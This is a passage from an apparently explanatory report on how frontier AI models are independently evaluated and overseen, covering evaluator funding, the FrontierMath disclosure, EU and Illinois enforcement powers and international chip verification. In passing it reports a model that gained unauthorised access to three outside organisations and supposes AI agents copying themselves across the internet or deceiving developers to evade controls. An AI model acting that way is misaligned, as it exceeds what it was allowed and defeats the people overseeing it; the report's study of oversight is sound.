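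The FrontierMath case was much less serious, and there is no evidence that anyone falsified a result. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, in November 2024. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see them and their solutions, apart from a set that Epoch AI was holding back. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal this involvement publicly, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

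Epoch AI has given slightly different accounts of what it could have told contributors. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that the contract specifically prevented it from disclosing the source of the funding. Epoch AI later stated that it could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both could be true if the contract allowed it to mention a sponsor but not to name OpenAI.

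In the same reply under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems. If OpenAI had trained on them, a high score would be little evidence of mathematical ability. Anyone who took OpenAI's results as evidence of that ability was therefore relying on the company's unwritten promise.

Epoch AI acknowledged that it had not communicated clearly enough and promised to tell contributors about sponsors and data access before they took part. It also prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This is an improvement, although OpenAI would still get the questions and could try to solve them itself.

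Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a later collection of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, and whose solutions a computer can check. Since nobody has the answers yet, they can't be leaked, and readers no longer need a promise about them, only a working checking program. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a client for work on that program in 2026, so the relationship continues but is now public.

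### Where AI evaluators get their money

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations that developers cite in 75 public safety reports and finds that developers carried out 68% of them themselves. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and developers fund some of them. The rest of the money comes from a small group of donors, companies and governments. These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose.

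METR has some of the strictest funding rules. It relies mainly on donations, with some public money from Britain and the EU. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading developers, or donations made at their direction. It does use a significant amount of free computing on the developers' models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says METR has to compete with developers for staff, because judging their increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who could work for them. Refusing the companies' money therefore makes it harder to pay the people it needs.

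Epoch AI relies mainly on donations, including a $22.7 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but it has also done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It says it seeks full editorial independence in such work and commits to disclosing industry sponsorship. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It cited fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations, and set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. This could make Apollo less dependent on donors. But if a developer whose models Apollo tests bought the monitoring software, Apollo would risk losing that developer as a customer. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security,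 Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits it to working against a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations, a danger created by competition for customers.

An evaluator that runs on donations and takes no money from developers can still depend on them, because they can punish it by withholding access. METR's 2026 pilot with four companies shows this. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, although the public would probably have found such comparisons useful. According to a reader's summary of a footnote in the report, posted as a comment under it, the companies could leave the pilot silently at any time, and METR held back unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing the pressure.

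### Other ways to choose and pay

Brundage and colleagues call evaluators' dependence on developers' payments an urgent problem and want progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. They don't recommend a particular alternative, because there is little evidence beyond Gujarat about which ones work.

Developers could all pay into a common fund that pays evaluators a fixed fee. The sums are modest. AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, has a target budget of $13 million for 14 staff over two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). That is about $460,000 per person per year, so 100 auditors would cost $46 million a year, which a levy of 0.1% on $50 billion of revenue would cover. But whoever runs the fund would become the evaluators' most important client. If the developers ran it together,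 evaluators would no longer need to please any one of them but would have a reason not to upset the industry. And as in Gujarat, a fund would not stop developers from picking lenient evaluators.

A third party could choose the evaluator instead, perhaps by lot, but a lottery needs enough competent candidates. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. These evaluators also specialise, so a random draw could send experts in AI deception to assess a biological risk. If only two organisations can do a job, a developer can cultivate good relations with both. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as they certainly would in AI, but longer assignments also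 give the two sides time to grow close.

The small number of AI developers causes a similar problem. In other fields, auditors' independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An evaluator that worked equally for five AI companies and had no other clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

Insurers have a different incentive, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer, or a business that uses its models, without an audit by someone the insurer chose. Brundage and colleagues consider this promising. Two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, and Kahn reports that the company has donated to AVERI. These ties are a possible conflict of interest, though they don't make the argument wrong.

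The main weakness of relying on insurers is that their financial interest is limited to the losses they have agreed to cover. An insurer with a policy capped at $1 billion loses the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay to find out which is more likely. It could also exclude the worst risks from the policy. Insurers might therefore pay for good audits of ordinary failures, such as faulty code or leaked data, and neglect the catastrophes that worry many evaluators most.

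Public money avoids both the developer's payments and the insurer's cap. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, and is larger than any private evaluator they list. But governments have their own interests. They may want AI companies to invest in their country, or may use the companies' models themselves. A new government can also cut an institute's budget, and government salaries make it hard to hire people whom developers also want. Unless the law grants it access, a public evaluator still has to ask the developer for it.

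### Do evaluators help the companies they test?

Some critics within the AI safety movement think that better funding wouldn't solve the problem, because evaluation itself does more harm than good. Evaluators look for evidence that a model is dangerous, and the company carries on unless they find some. Prominent experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and evaluators admit that their tests can't establish that a system is safe, so the critics think developers should have to show that their work is safe before they continue. Currently, charities and taxpayers pay for the evaluations, and the companies get free testing and good publicity.

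The critics add that finding a danger achieves little unless a law stops the company from going ahead, and that evaluators use up money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for such laws. Reassuring results may even weaken the case for such laws, because an official who hears that today's model can't cause a catastrophe may relax even if the next model could cause one.

They also doubt that evaluators are independent in any deeper sense. Many evaluators used to work for developers, may want to again, and share friends and donors with people who still work there. Brundage, for example, spent seven years at OpenAI. Evaluators who share a background with developers' staff may overlook the same dangers, and may hesitate to embarrass friends or future employers.

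Defenders reply that shared staff are common wherever expertise is scarce. Financial regulators recruit from banks because they need people who understand banking, and a developer could more easily fool an AI evaluator if none of its staff had worked on large models. Defenders would rather judge evaluators by what they do. By that standard, Apollo's public complaint about OpenAI and METR's disagreement with Anthropic both count in the evaluators' favour. But outsiders can't see the criticisms an evaluator decided not to publish, so its public conduct isn't enough to judge it by. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. If that would exclude too many experts, recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit. Lead auditors would own no direct stake in the company they audit.

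Defenders argue that evaluators help legislators, who can more easily require a test if it already exists and somebody knows how to run it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI supports this. Companies that sign it commit to independent outside evaluation insofar as they can find qualified evaluators, so the commitment would have no effect if there were none. Defenders also point to medicine, where strict rules took decades. The United States did not require drug makers to prove that their products work until 1962, after a series of weaker laws and the thalidomide disaster.

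*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR did not mean to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. With this statement, METR answers the charge that it misleads people, but also concedes that the oversight was missing.

The critics' point about the burden of proof applies most clearly when a developer treats "no danger found" as permission to release a model. It applies less when the developer has to argue in writing that its model is safe and an outsider checks the argument for flaws, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. Even then, no law yet requires the developer to stop if its argument fails. The worry about reassuring results is harder to act on, because people would soon learn to ignore evaluators who published only alarming findings.

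### Auditing the auditors

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit. It decides which firms may audit companies listed on US stock markets, investigates their work and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, for instance by having a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit. It could also withdraw accreditation. The government would approve its standards, but the body could pay higher salaries than a government department.

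To make it harder for any one interest to control this body, Brundage and colleagues propose varied funding sources, a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and a role for several governments in appointing and removing board members. Auditors could earn accreditation at several levels and in specialities such as biosecurity. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* adds public registers of members, complaints procedures, peer review and published disciplinary decisions. It also suggests that auditors' membership agreements should let the overseer see client information. Without that access, an inspector could check an auditor's paperwork but not whether the conclusions followed from the evidence.

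Accreditation alone would probably change little. Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified and knew they could lose their licence for a false report, yet nearly three in ten of their readings falsely showed compliance. The threat was weak because hardly anyone re-measured the pollution. At present, an AI evaluator risks losing access if it is too harsh on a developer, but risks little if it is too lenient. If an overseer actively inspected evaluators' work, a lenient evaluator could lose its accreditation.

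The public would have to take the overseer's word too, so there would still be the question of who checks the overseer. It would probably recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers and evaluators. The American overseer of auditors has had this problem. In 2019, the US financial regulator fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because KPMG had used stolen information about which of its audits the overseer planned to inspect. KPMG had hired former employees of the overseer, and some of them had helped it get the information.

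Still, an overseer can give outsiders evidence to judge it by if it repeats a random sample of audits and publishes the differences. A false reassurance would survive a repeat audit only if the second team made the same mistake or the overseer hid what it found. The people who repeat the audits should have nothing to gain from either side, like the colleges in Gujarat that could never win the work they were checking. University researchers might do this for AI if they didn't also want jobs or research money from developers. But an overseer often won't be able to tell a lenient audit from one that missed a problem by chance until two competent teams can usually reach the same result on the same model.

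## What public authorities need in order to check

A private overseer can repeat an audit only if the developer lets a second team in. If the developer refuses, someone needs the legal power to insist. To run checks that don't depend on the developer's cooperation, a public body would need technical staff, secure computers, the power to compel access and documents, the right to arrive unannounced, penalties for false statements, protection for employees who report problems, and the authority to act on a bad result.

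As of December 2026, no public body has all seven. The EU has the widest legal powers but few staff to use them, while the UK's AI Security Institute has the staff but no powers. The US federal government has forced a developer to withdraw two models, but won't release information about its testing framework.

| | European Union | Illinois | California | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
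| Compelled access | To documents and models | For a private auditor, from 2028 | No | No |
| Unannounced visits to AI developers | No | No | No | No |
| Largest fine for a false statement | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | None |
| Protection for employees who report | Yes | Yes, mainly for safety staff | Yes, mainly for safety staff | General employment law |
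| Power to stop a model | Yes | No | No | No |

### Access that a developer cannot refuse

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from these companies. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the model, including its source code, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, which reproduces the legal text. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

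The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights, the computers that run the model and every level of access that the developer's employees have, whereas OpenAI's embedded evaluators had to negotiate for much less. The developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

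When choosing experts, the Commission must also consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. It would therefore have to consider the agreements that Apollo and Transluce have with OpenAI. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude either organization, which is probably wise because so few people can do the work.

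The AI Office began by requesting documents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) counts more than 30 recipients but gives the date as 1 September. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office did this after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient.

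Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One difficulty is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. If the exclusion covers models still in internal testing, the EU can't use its strongest powers during that period, when outsiders know least about them.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Companies are exempt if they can't find a qualified evaluator or if the model is similar to one already found safe enough. The company still chooses the evaluator. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the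 EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that companies that haven't signed the code, most prominently Meta, can expect more requests for information.

### A yearly audit in Illinois

American state laws have mostly relied on what developers choose to write down. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that under such laws developers assess and disclose their own risks, whereas Illinois adds a check by a third party.

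The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect in January 2027 and its audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*), so no developer has yet undergone an audit under it. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that trained its models more efficiently could build an equally dangerous model and stay below the operations threshold.

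The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer hires and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules. It can also restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

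The auditor checks whether the company has done what the law requires, which is largely to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, but the law doesn't specify what they should be. Suppose one developer promises to stop if its model solves at least 20 of 40 network-attack tasks, and another promises to stop at 39. If both models solve 25, the first developer must stop or fail its audit, while the second can continue and pass.

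Illinois officials will also see less than the auditor does. The developer must send them the report with redactions, and any access they request also comes with redactions. They therefore have to trust the auditor about the redacted material, and trust the developer that it had a lawful reason to redact it. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and give its reasons, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

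### Staff and secure computers

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people in July 2026. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people by 2030.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Public vs Private Bodies*, which compares audits in nine industries. They took the number of staff that US public bodies use for auditing in each industry and scaled it to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. If AI needs as much public auditing as nuclear safety or the life sciences, a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU would need hundreds of auditors. They call this a rough first estimate, and it assumes that the work grows in proportion to revenue. They also expect that a demanding test for a single threat could occupy up to a dozen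 people. At that rate, the EU's 36 people could test for three threats at once, but nobody would be left to read documents or write legal decisions.

The mix of skills an authority needs also depends on whether it assesses products itself. More than 70% of the US Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams are technical specialists, because the agency assesses complicated products itself. An authority that only supervises private auditors can manage with more generalists. The EU can bring in outside experts for particular evaluations and has appointed a lead scientific adviser, but its own staff still have to be able to recognise a bad evaluation.

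A regulator also needs somewhere secure to run the model. A single server with eight high-end AI chips can hold a model with 400 billion weights in memory, since at two bytes per weight it takes up 800 gigabytes. Protecting that server is harder, because the model could be worth billions, spies and criminals would know where to find it, and few public bodies have ever had to protect anything like it.

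Testing on the developer's own machines avoids the extra copy but means relying on the developer again to some extent. The Commission can order a company to switch off its logs, but an evaluator connecting from outside can't easily check whether the company has complied, or whether the model answering is the one requested. Secure hardware with attestation could help with both problems if the regulator has staff who can read the code that the chip signs.

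### Arriving without warning

Regulators in other fields sometimes inspect without notice. American nuclear plants must give inspectors immediate access, and their staff must not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. EU competition officials can arrive unannounced at a company's offices and copy files. In 2008 the European Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million because somebody had broken a seal that inspectors left on a door overnight.

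Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as one option for embedded assessments, but no AI law examined here provides for them. Under the AI Act, the Commission's request for access to a model must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline, so the developer always has advance notice. A dishonest company could use that time to swap in a better-behaved model or to arrange for someone to read every monitoring alert for one month.

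An inspector who arrived unannounced could ask to see yesterday's alerts and who opened them. This would work best if companies were required to keep such records, since a company can quickly delete files before an inspector sees them. Inspectors would also need training to know where to look. Without it, they would learn little, whether or not the company expected them.

### Lies and the people who know about them

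If a regulator must rely on the developer for some facts, a penalty for lying gives it more reason to believe what the developer says. The EU can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. Illinois and California also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including statements to the public. Both states exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Without this exemption, developers might say as little as possible, because even honest ones misjudge their own models.

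How well a fine deters false statements depends partly on its size. Illinois can charge at most $1 million for a first violation, which a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% of yearly revenue would cost the same company $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. If the company thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $100,000 in Illinois and $150 million in the EU. A false statement that brought a release forward by a week could easily be worth more than $100,000 and perhaps more than $150 million. Damage to the company's reputation and lawsuits from investors would add to the cost of being caught.

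Regulators can fine a company for a lie only if they find out about it, and employees are often the only people who could tell them. The Illinois law forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the company's response.

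A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Outside auditors are also missing from the list of people to whom covered employees can report with protection, although they are the most likely to be asking questions. An employee who tells an auditor that nobody read the alerts for a month may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general. The legislature could fix this with a short amendment.

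The EU has opened channels for whistleblowers, for the public and for businesses that build on other companies' models, and an EU directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. These channels might have been useful in July. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

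Mandatory incident reports might not have done better. Illinois will require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most of the definition covers only incidents that involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. An incident in which an AI deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. It's debatable whether the July break-in would have qualified.

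### Authority to act on a bad result

Gujarat's dirtiest factories reduced their pollution because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. In AI, the EU comes closest to having such authority. It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the case is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage, and the company appears to have breached the AI Act.

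The Commission says it will use these powers sparingly. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the Commission's first tool of choice, with formal powers for when dialogue isn't enough. Talking is quicker than litigating, and a company may be more candid in a conversation than in a legal reply. But if nobody expects a regulator to act, it depends on companies' goodwill again. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier seemed to address that worry in September, when he told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

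The UK's AI Security Institute can't order developers to do anything. It tests models by agreement with their developers and doesn't certify them as safe. Developers don't fund the institute, but it still can't test their models if they stop inviting it. So far the leading companies have continued to cooperate, and the institute does publish unwelcome results, such as its findings on Astra. But a company with something serious to hide would be the most likely to withdraw.

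In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI later limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

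The episode shows that a government can stop a model within days if it wants to. It also shows why the government needs a published standard for doing so. Without one, a developer can't know in advance what would satisfy the government, and the public can't tell whether the two models were dangerous in June, whether they were safe by July, or whether they were only useful in a negotiation.

Several American proposals would put this authority on a clearer footing. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three from June:

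- **The Great American AI Act**, a draft by a Republican and a Democratic member of Congress, would have licensed private bodies oversee the most advanced models. If a model posed an imminent threat, they would notify attorneys general, who could ask a court to stop it.
- **Anthropic** would let the government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky.
- **OpenAI** would give the government an advisory role only.

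Fathom campaigns for licensed private verifiers, so it isn't a neutral judge of the three. Going through a court protects a company from an arbitrary official, but judges need time and evidence, and an agent that is copying itself across the internet would keep spreading in the meantime. The EU's interim measures are faster but put more trust in the Commission. A compromise would let officials impose a short halt on their own authority and require a court to approve anything longer.

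In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could bring fines of up to about $91 million, far more than Illinois can impose but much less than the EU's maximum for a large developer.

### Which checks can private firms do?

Public bodies can't do everything themselves. Stein and colleagues compared how governments divide the work between public and private auditors in nine industries, including aircraft safety, radio equipment, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Their comparison offers some guidance on what public bodies could delegate, though most of the cases are American.

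Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the possible harm was severe, the risk was poorly understood, claims were expensive to verify and the auditor had to see sensitive information. They also did more in industries dominated by a few firms, because there was less to audit. Nuclear cybersecurity is one example. Private bodies do most of the testing of radio equipment, because there is a huge variety of devices, the tests are fairly standard and a faulty device poses little danger.

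For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that government staff, or experts the government appoints, be directly involved when testing for critical dangers requires access to a model's internals or to secret information. They say private auditors, under public supervision, could examine how a company is run and most of its security, and could run standard black-box tests.

The study describes how governments divide the work but doesn't measure whether the division succeeds. An authority that delegates too much can lose the knowledge it needs to notice when somebody is misleading it. The US aviation authority is heavily involved in certifying aircraft, but it let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the authority about the software involved.

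The nine-industry study supports Illinois's use of private firms to check whether companies follow their own procedures. But Illinois requires only "demonstrated competence" from the auditors and sets up no body to accredit or inspect them. The Great American AI Act would give private verifiers the harder job of testing the models themselves for catastrophic risk. Stein and colleagues would want public bodies to take part in that testing. The Act's supporters reply that governments can't keep pace with the technology or hire enough experts. That fairly describes the EU's 36-person unit, but the UK's institute shows that a government can build a strong team if it pays for one.

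Private firms could do the routine checks every year, while a smaller public team kept the right to repeat any of them and did the most sensitive tests itself. The public team would have to run some tests regularly, even when it suspected nothing, or it would soon lose the skill to do them.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of favouring large firms

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for more regulation than any of these governments has enacted, apart from some of the EU's powers. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a US law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training before it produced a dangerous model. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a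 general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent the rules to its own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Critics of the Illinois law made a similar accusation, according to the headline of Reed's *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* (2026).

The charge has a sound basis, because compliance has large fixed costs. If an audit and the staff to support it cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer that had just passed Illinois's threshold of $500 million, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Large companies can also have their lawyers help write the standards, and can hire away the few people who know how to meet them.

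Other parts of the proposal could put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the Illinois audit, and a federal law could have a similar threshold. The compulsory wait would hold back whichever company was ahead, giving the others two or three months to catch up. The power to block training that Amodei proposes could also hurt Anthropic, which the government has already forced to withdraw models.

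Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to look closely at the details. A rule that let established developers choose the standards board's members would deserve the accusation of self-interest, whereas a public fee fixed in proportion to revenue would mostly avoid it. But the case for outside testing doesn't depend on who makes it, and developers that oppose regulation have an interest too.

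### What a government may do with the findings

A public body could find a danger and keep quiet about it, because governments want some of the abilities they test for. A model that can break into a well-defended network would be valuable to an intelligence agency, which might prefer that the weakness the model exploits stay unfixed. The US National Security Agency did something similar with ordinary software when it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years in order to use it. The agency's method for exploiting the flaw leaked in 2017, and criminals built it into the WannaCry attack, which disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England.

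A government can also use its powers over AI companies for reasons unrelated to safety. It could delay a model from a company that had criticised it, or approve one from a company it favoured, and cite secret test results in either case. The American arrangements do little to prevent this. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still declining to explain its testing framework in early November.

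Under Illinois law, the public will not be able to use freedom-of-information requests to obtain incident reports, reports by safety staff, companies' assessments of their internal models or any unredacted audit that reaches the state. But the state must publish anonymous summaries of incidents every year from January 2029. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so if a federal agency used a model in a dangerous but legal way, neither the developer nor the auditor would have to consider it.

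Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed report of how to defeat a model's safeguards would also show others how to do it. The EU protects the company against an unfair decision by giving it the Commission's preliminary findings, access to the evidence and at least 21 days to reply, but it gives the public less. A government could reassure people without publishing the sensitive parts by stating its standard before the test, publishing the date and result of every test, and letting a court or a parliamentary committee with security clearance read the rest. An authority that wanted to hide a result would then have to deceive several bodies, some of them run by its political opponents.

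### When neither state accepts the other's word

None of these powers works across borders against an unwilling government. If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, American inspectors couldn't fine a Chinese laboratory, and each side would suspect the other's regulator of helping its companies cheat. Each government would need evidence that didn't depend on the honesty of the other state or its developers.

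Most proposals start with computer chips, because large-scale training is hard to do without them. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can in practice do about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training. To complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips.

With cooling and other equipment, these might draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small town. Newer chips would reduce the number. Only a few companies can make such chips, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide from satellites.

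Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors could use this. Chinchilla was an AI model, and the proposal has three parts:

1. While a model is training, each chip occasionally records a short code for the current weights, much like a cryptographic commitment.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the training at random and repeat them, on computers that both sides trust, to see whether they lead from one recorded code to the next.
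3. The states track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a country secretly used 1% of its declared chips for forbidden training, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The same 3/*n* rule limits what can be concluded from a safety test that finds no failures, but it helps inspectors here because large-scale forbidden training needs thousands of chips. Checking declared chips can't detect training on chips the country never declared.

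*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of methods that states could use to check on each other. With little or no cooperation from the other state, they can look for undeclared data centres with satellites, track energy use, customs records and payments, and encourage insiders to talk. With the other state's consent, they could also inspect data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The third kind relies on changes to the chips themselves, such as built-in reporting of their location.

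Since any one verification method can fail, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. If each layer independently had only a 40% chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it less than 5% of the time (0.6⁶). In practice, the layers would not be perfectly independent, because a state that could silence its engineers could probably also tamper with its monitoring devices.

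Several parts of such a system already exist. Epoch AI uses satellite images and public permits to estimate the size of large data centres. Some recent AI chips support hardware attestation, and Nvidia has built software, optional for customers, that can estimate where its chips are. The United States restricts chip exports, but its prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases, so nobody has a complete count of who owns which chips. International nuclear inspections provide a model for visits.

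There is no agreement yet, nor an inspectorate to verify one. Chips don't routinely record the codes that Shavit's proposal needs, and nobody has shown that the monitoring devices would withstand an attack by a state that had them in its own buildings. Baker and colleagues conclude that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under pressure. States could start sooner with satellites, declared data centres and in-person inspections, but they would be more likely to miss violations.

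Counting chips also becomes less informative as training methods improve. If better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take about 3,600 in two years, and a building for those is much easier to hide. Inspectors would then have to lower the threshold and watch many more sites. They would also need a way to check how people use existing models, since a state could obey every limit on training and still use a dangerous model.

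## How findings reach people who cannot check them

An evaluator with full access, secure funding and a regulator behind it would still have to tell people what it found, and most of them would see only a headline. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before came with a wide range and applied only to well-specified tasks. The one-line summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) omitted both facts, describing Anthropic as "developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from a much smaller outlet, included both and mentioned Anthropic's redactions in its headline.

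Most readers of either article couldn't tell whether METR was right, but they could find out what kind of work METR had done and how many of the facts behind its conclusion it had published.

### Producing facts and analysing evidence

A 2026 forum post on outside risk assessment by Buck, a user who works at Redwood Research, separates two jobs that people often lump together: producing new facts and analysing evidence. An evaluator produces a new fact by running a hacking test and reporting that the model solved 4 of 40 tasks, and analyses evidence by reading a developer's safety argument and deciding whether the facts support it. Buck thinks the two jobs need different skills and sees little reason for one organisation to do both. Buck expects that when AI becomes seriously dangerous, only a small share of the facts relevant to the risk should come from outsiders, with the developer reporting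 the rest.

An evaluator can make errors in testing a model or in analyzing the facts. To find an error in a test, a second team usually has to repeat the test, and that requires access to the model. An error in analysis is easier to find because any expert with the same facts can spot it without such access, but only if the evaluator publishes those facts.

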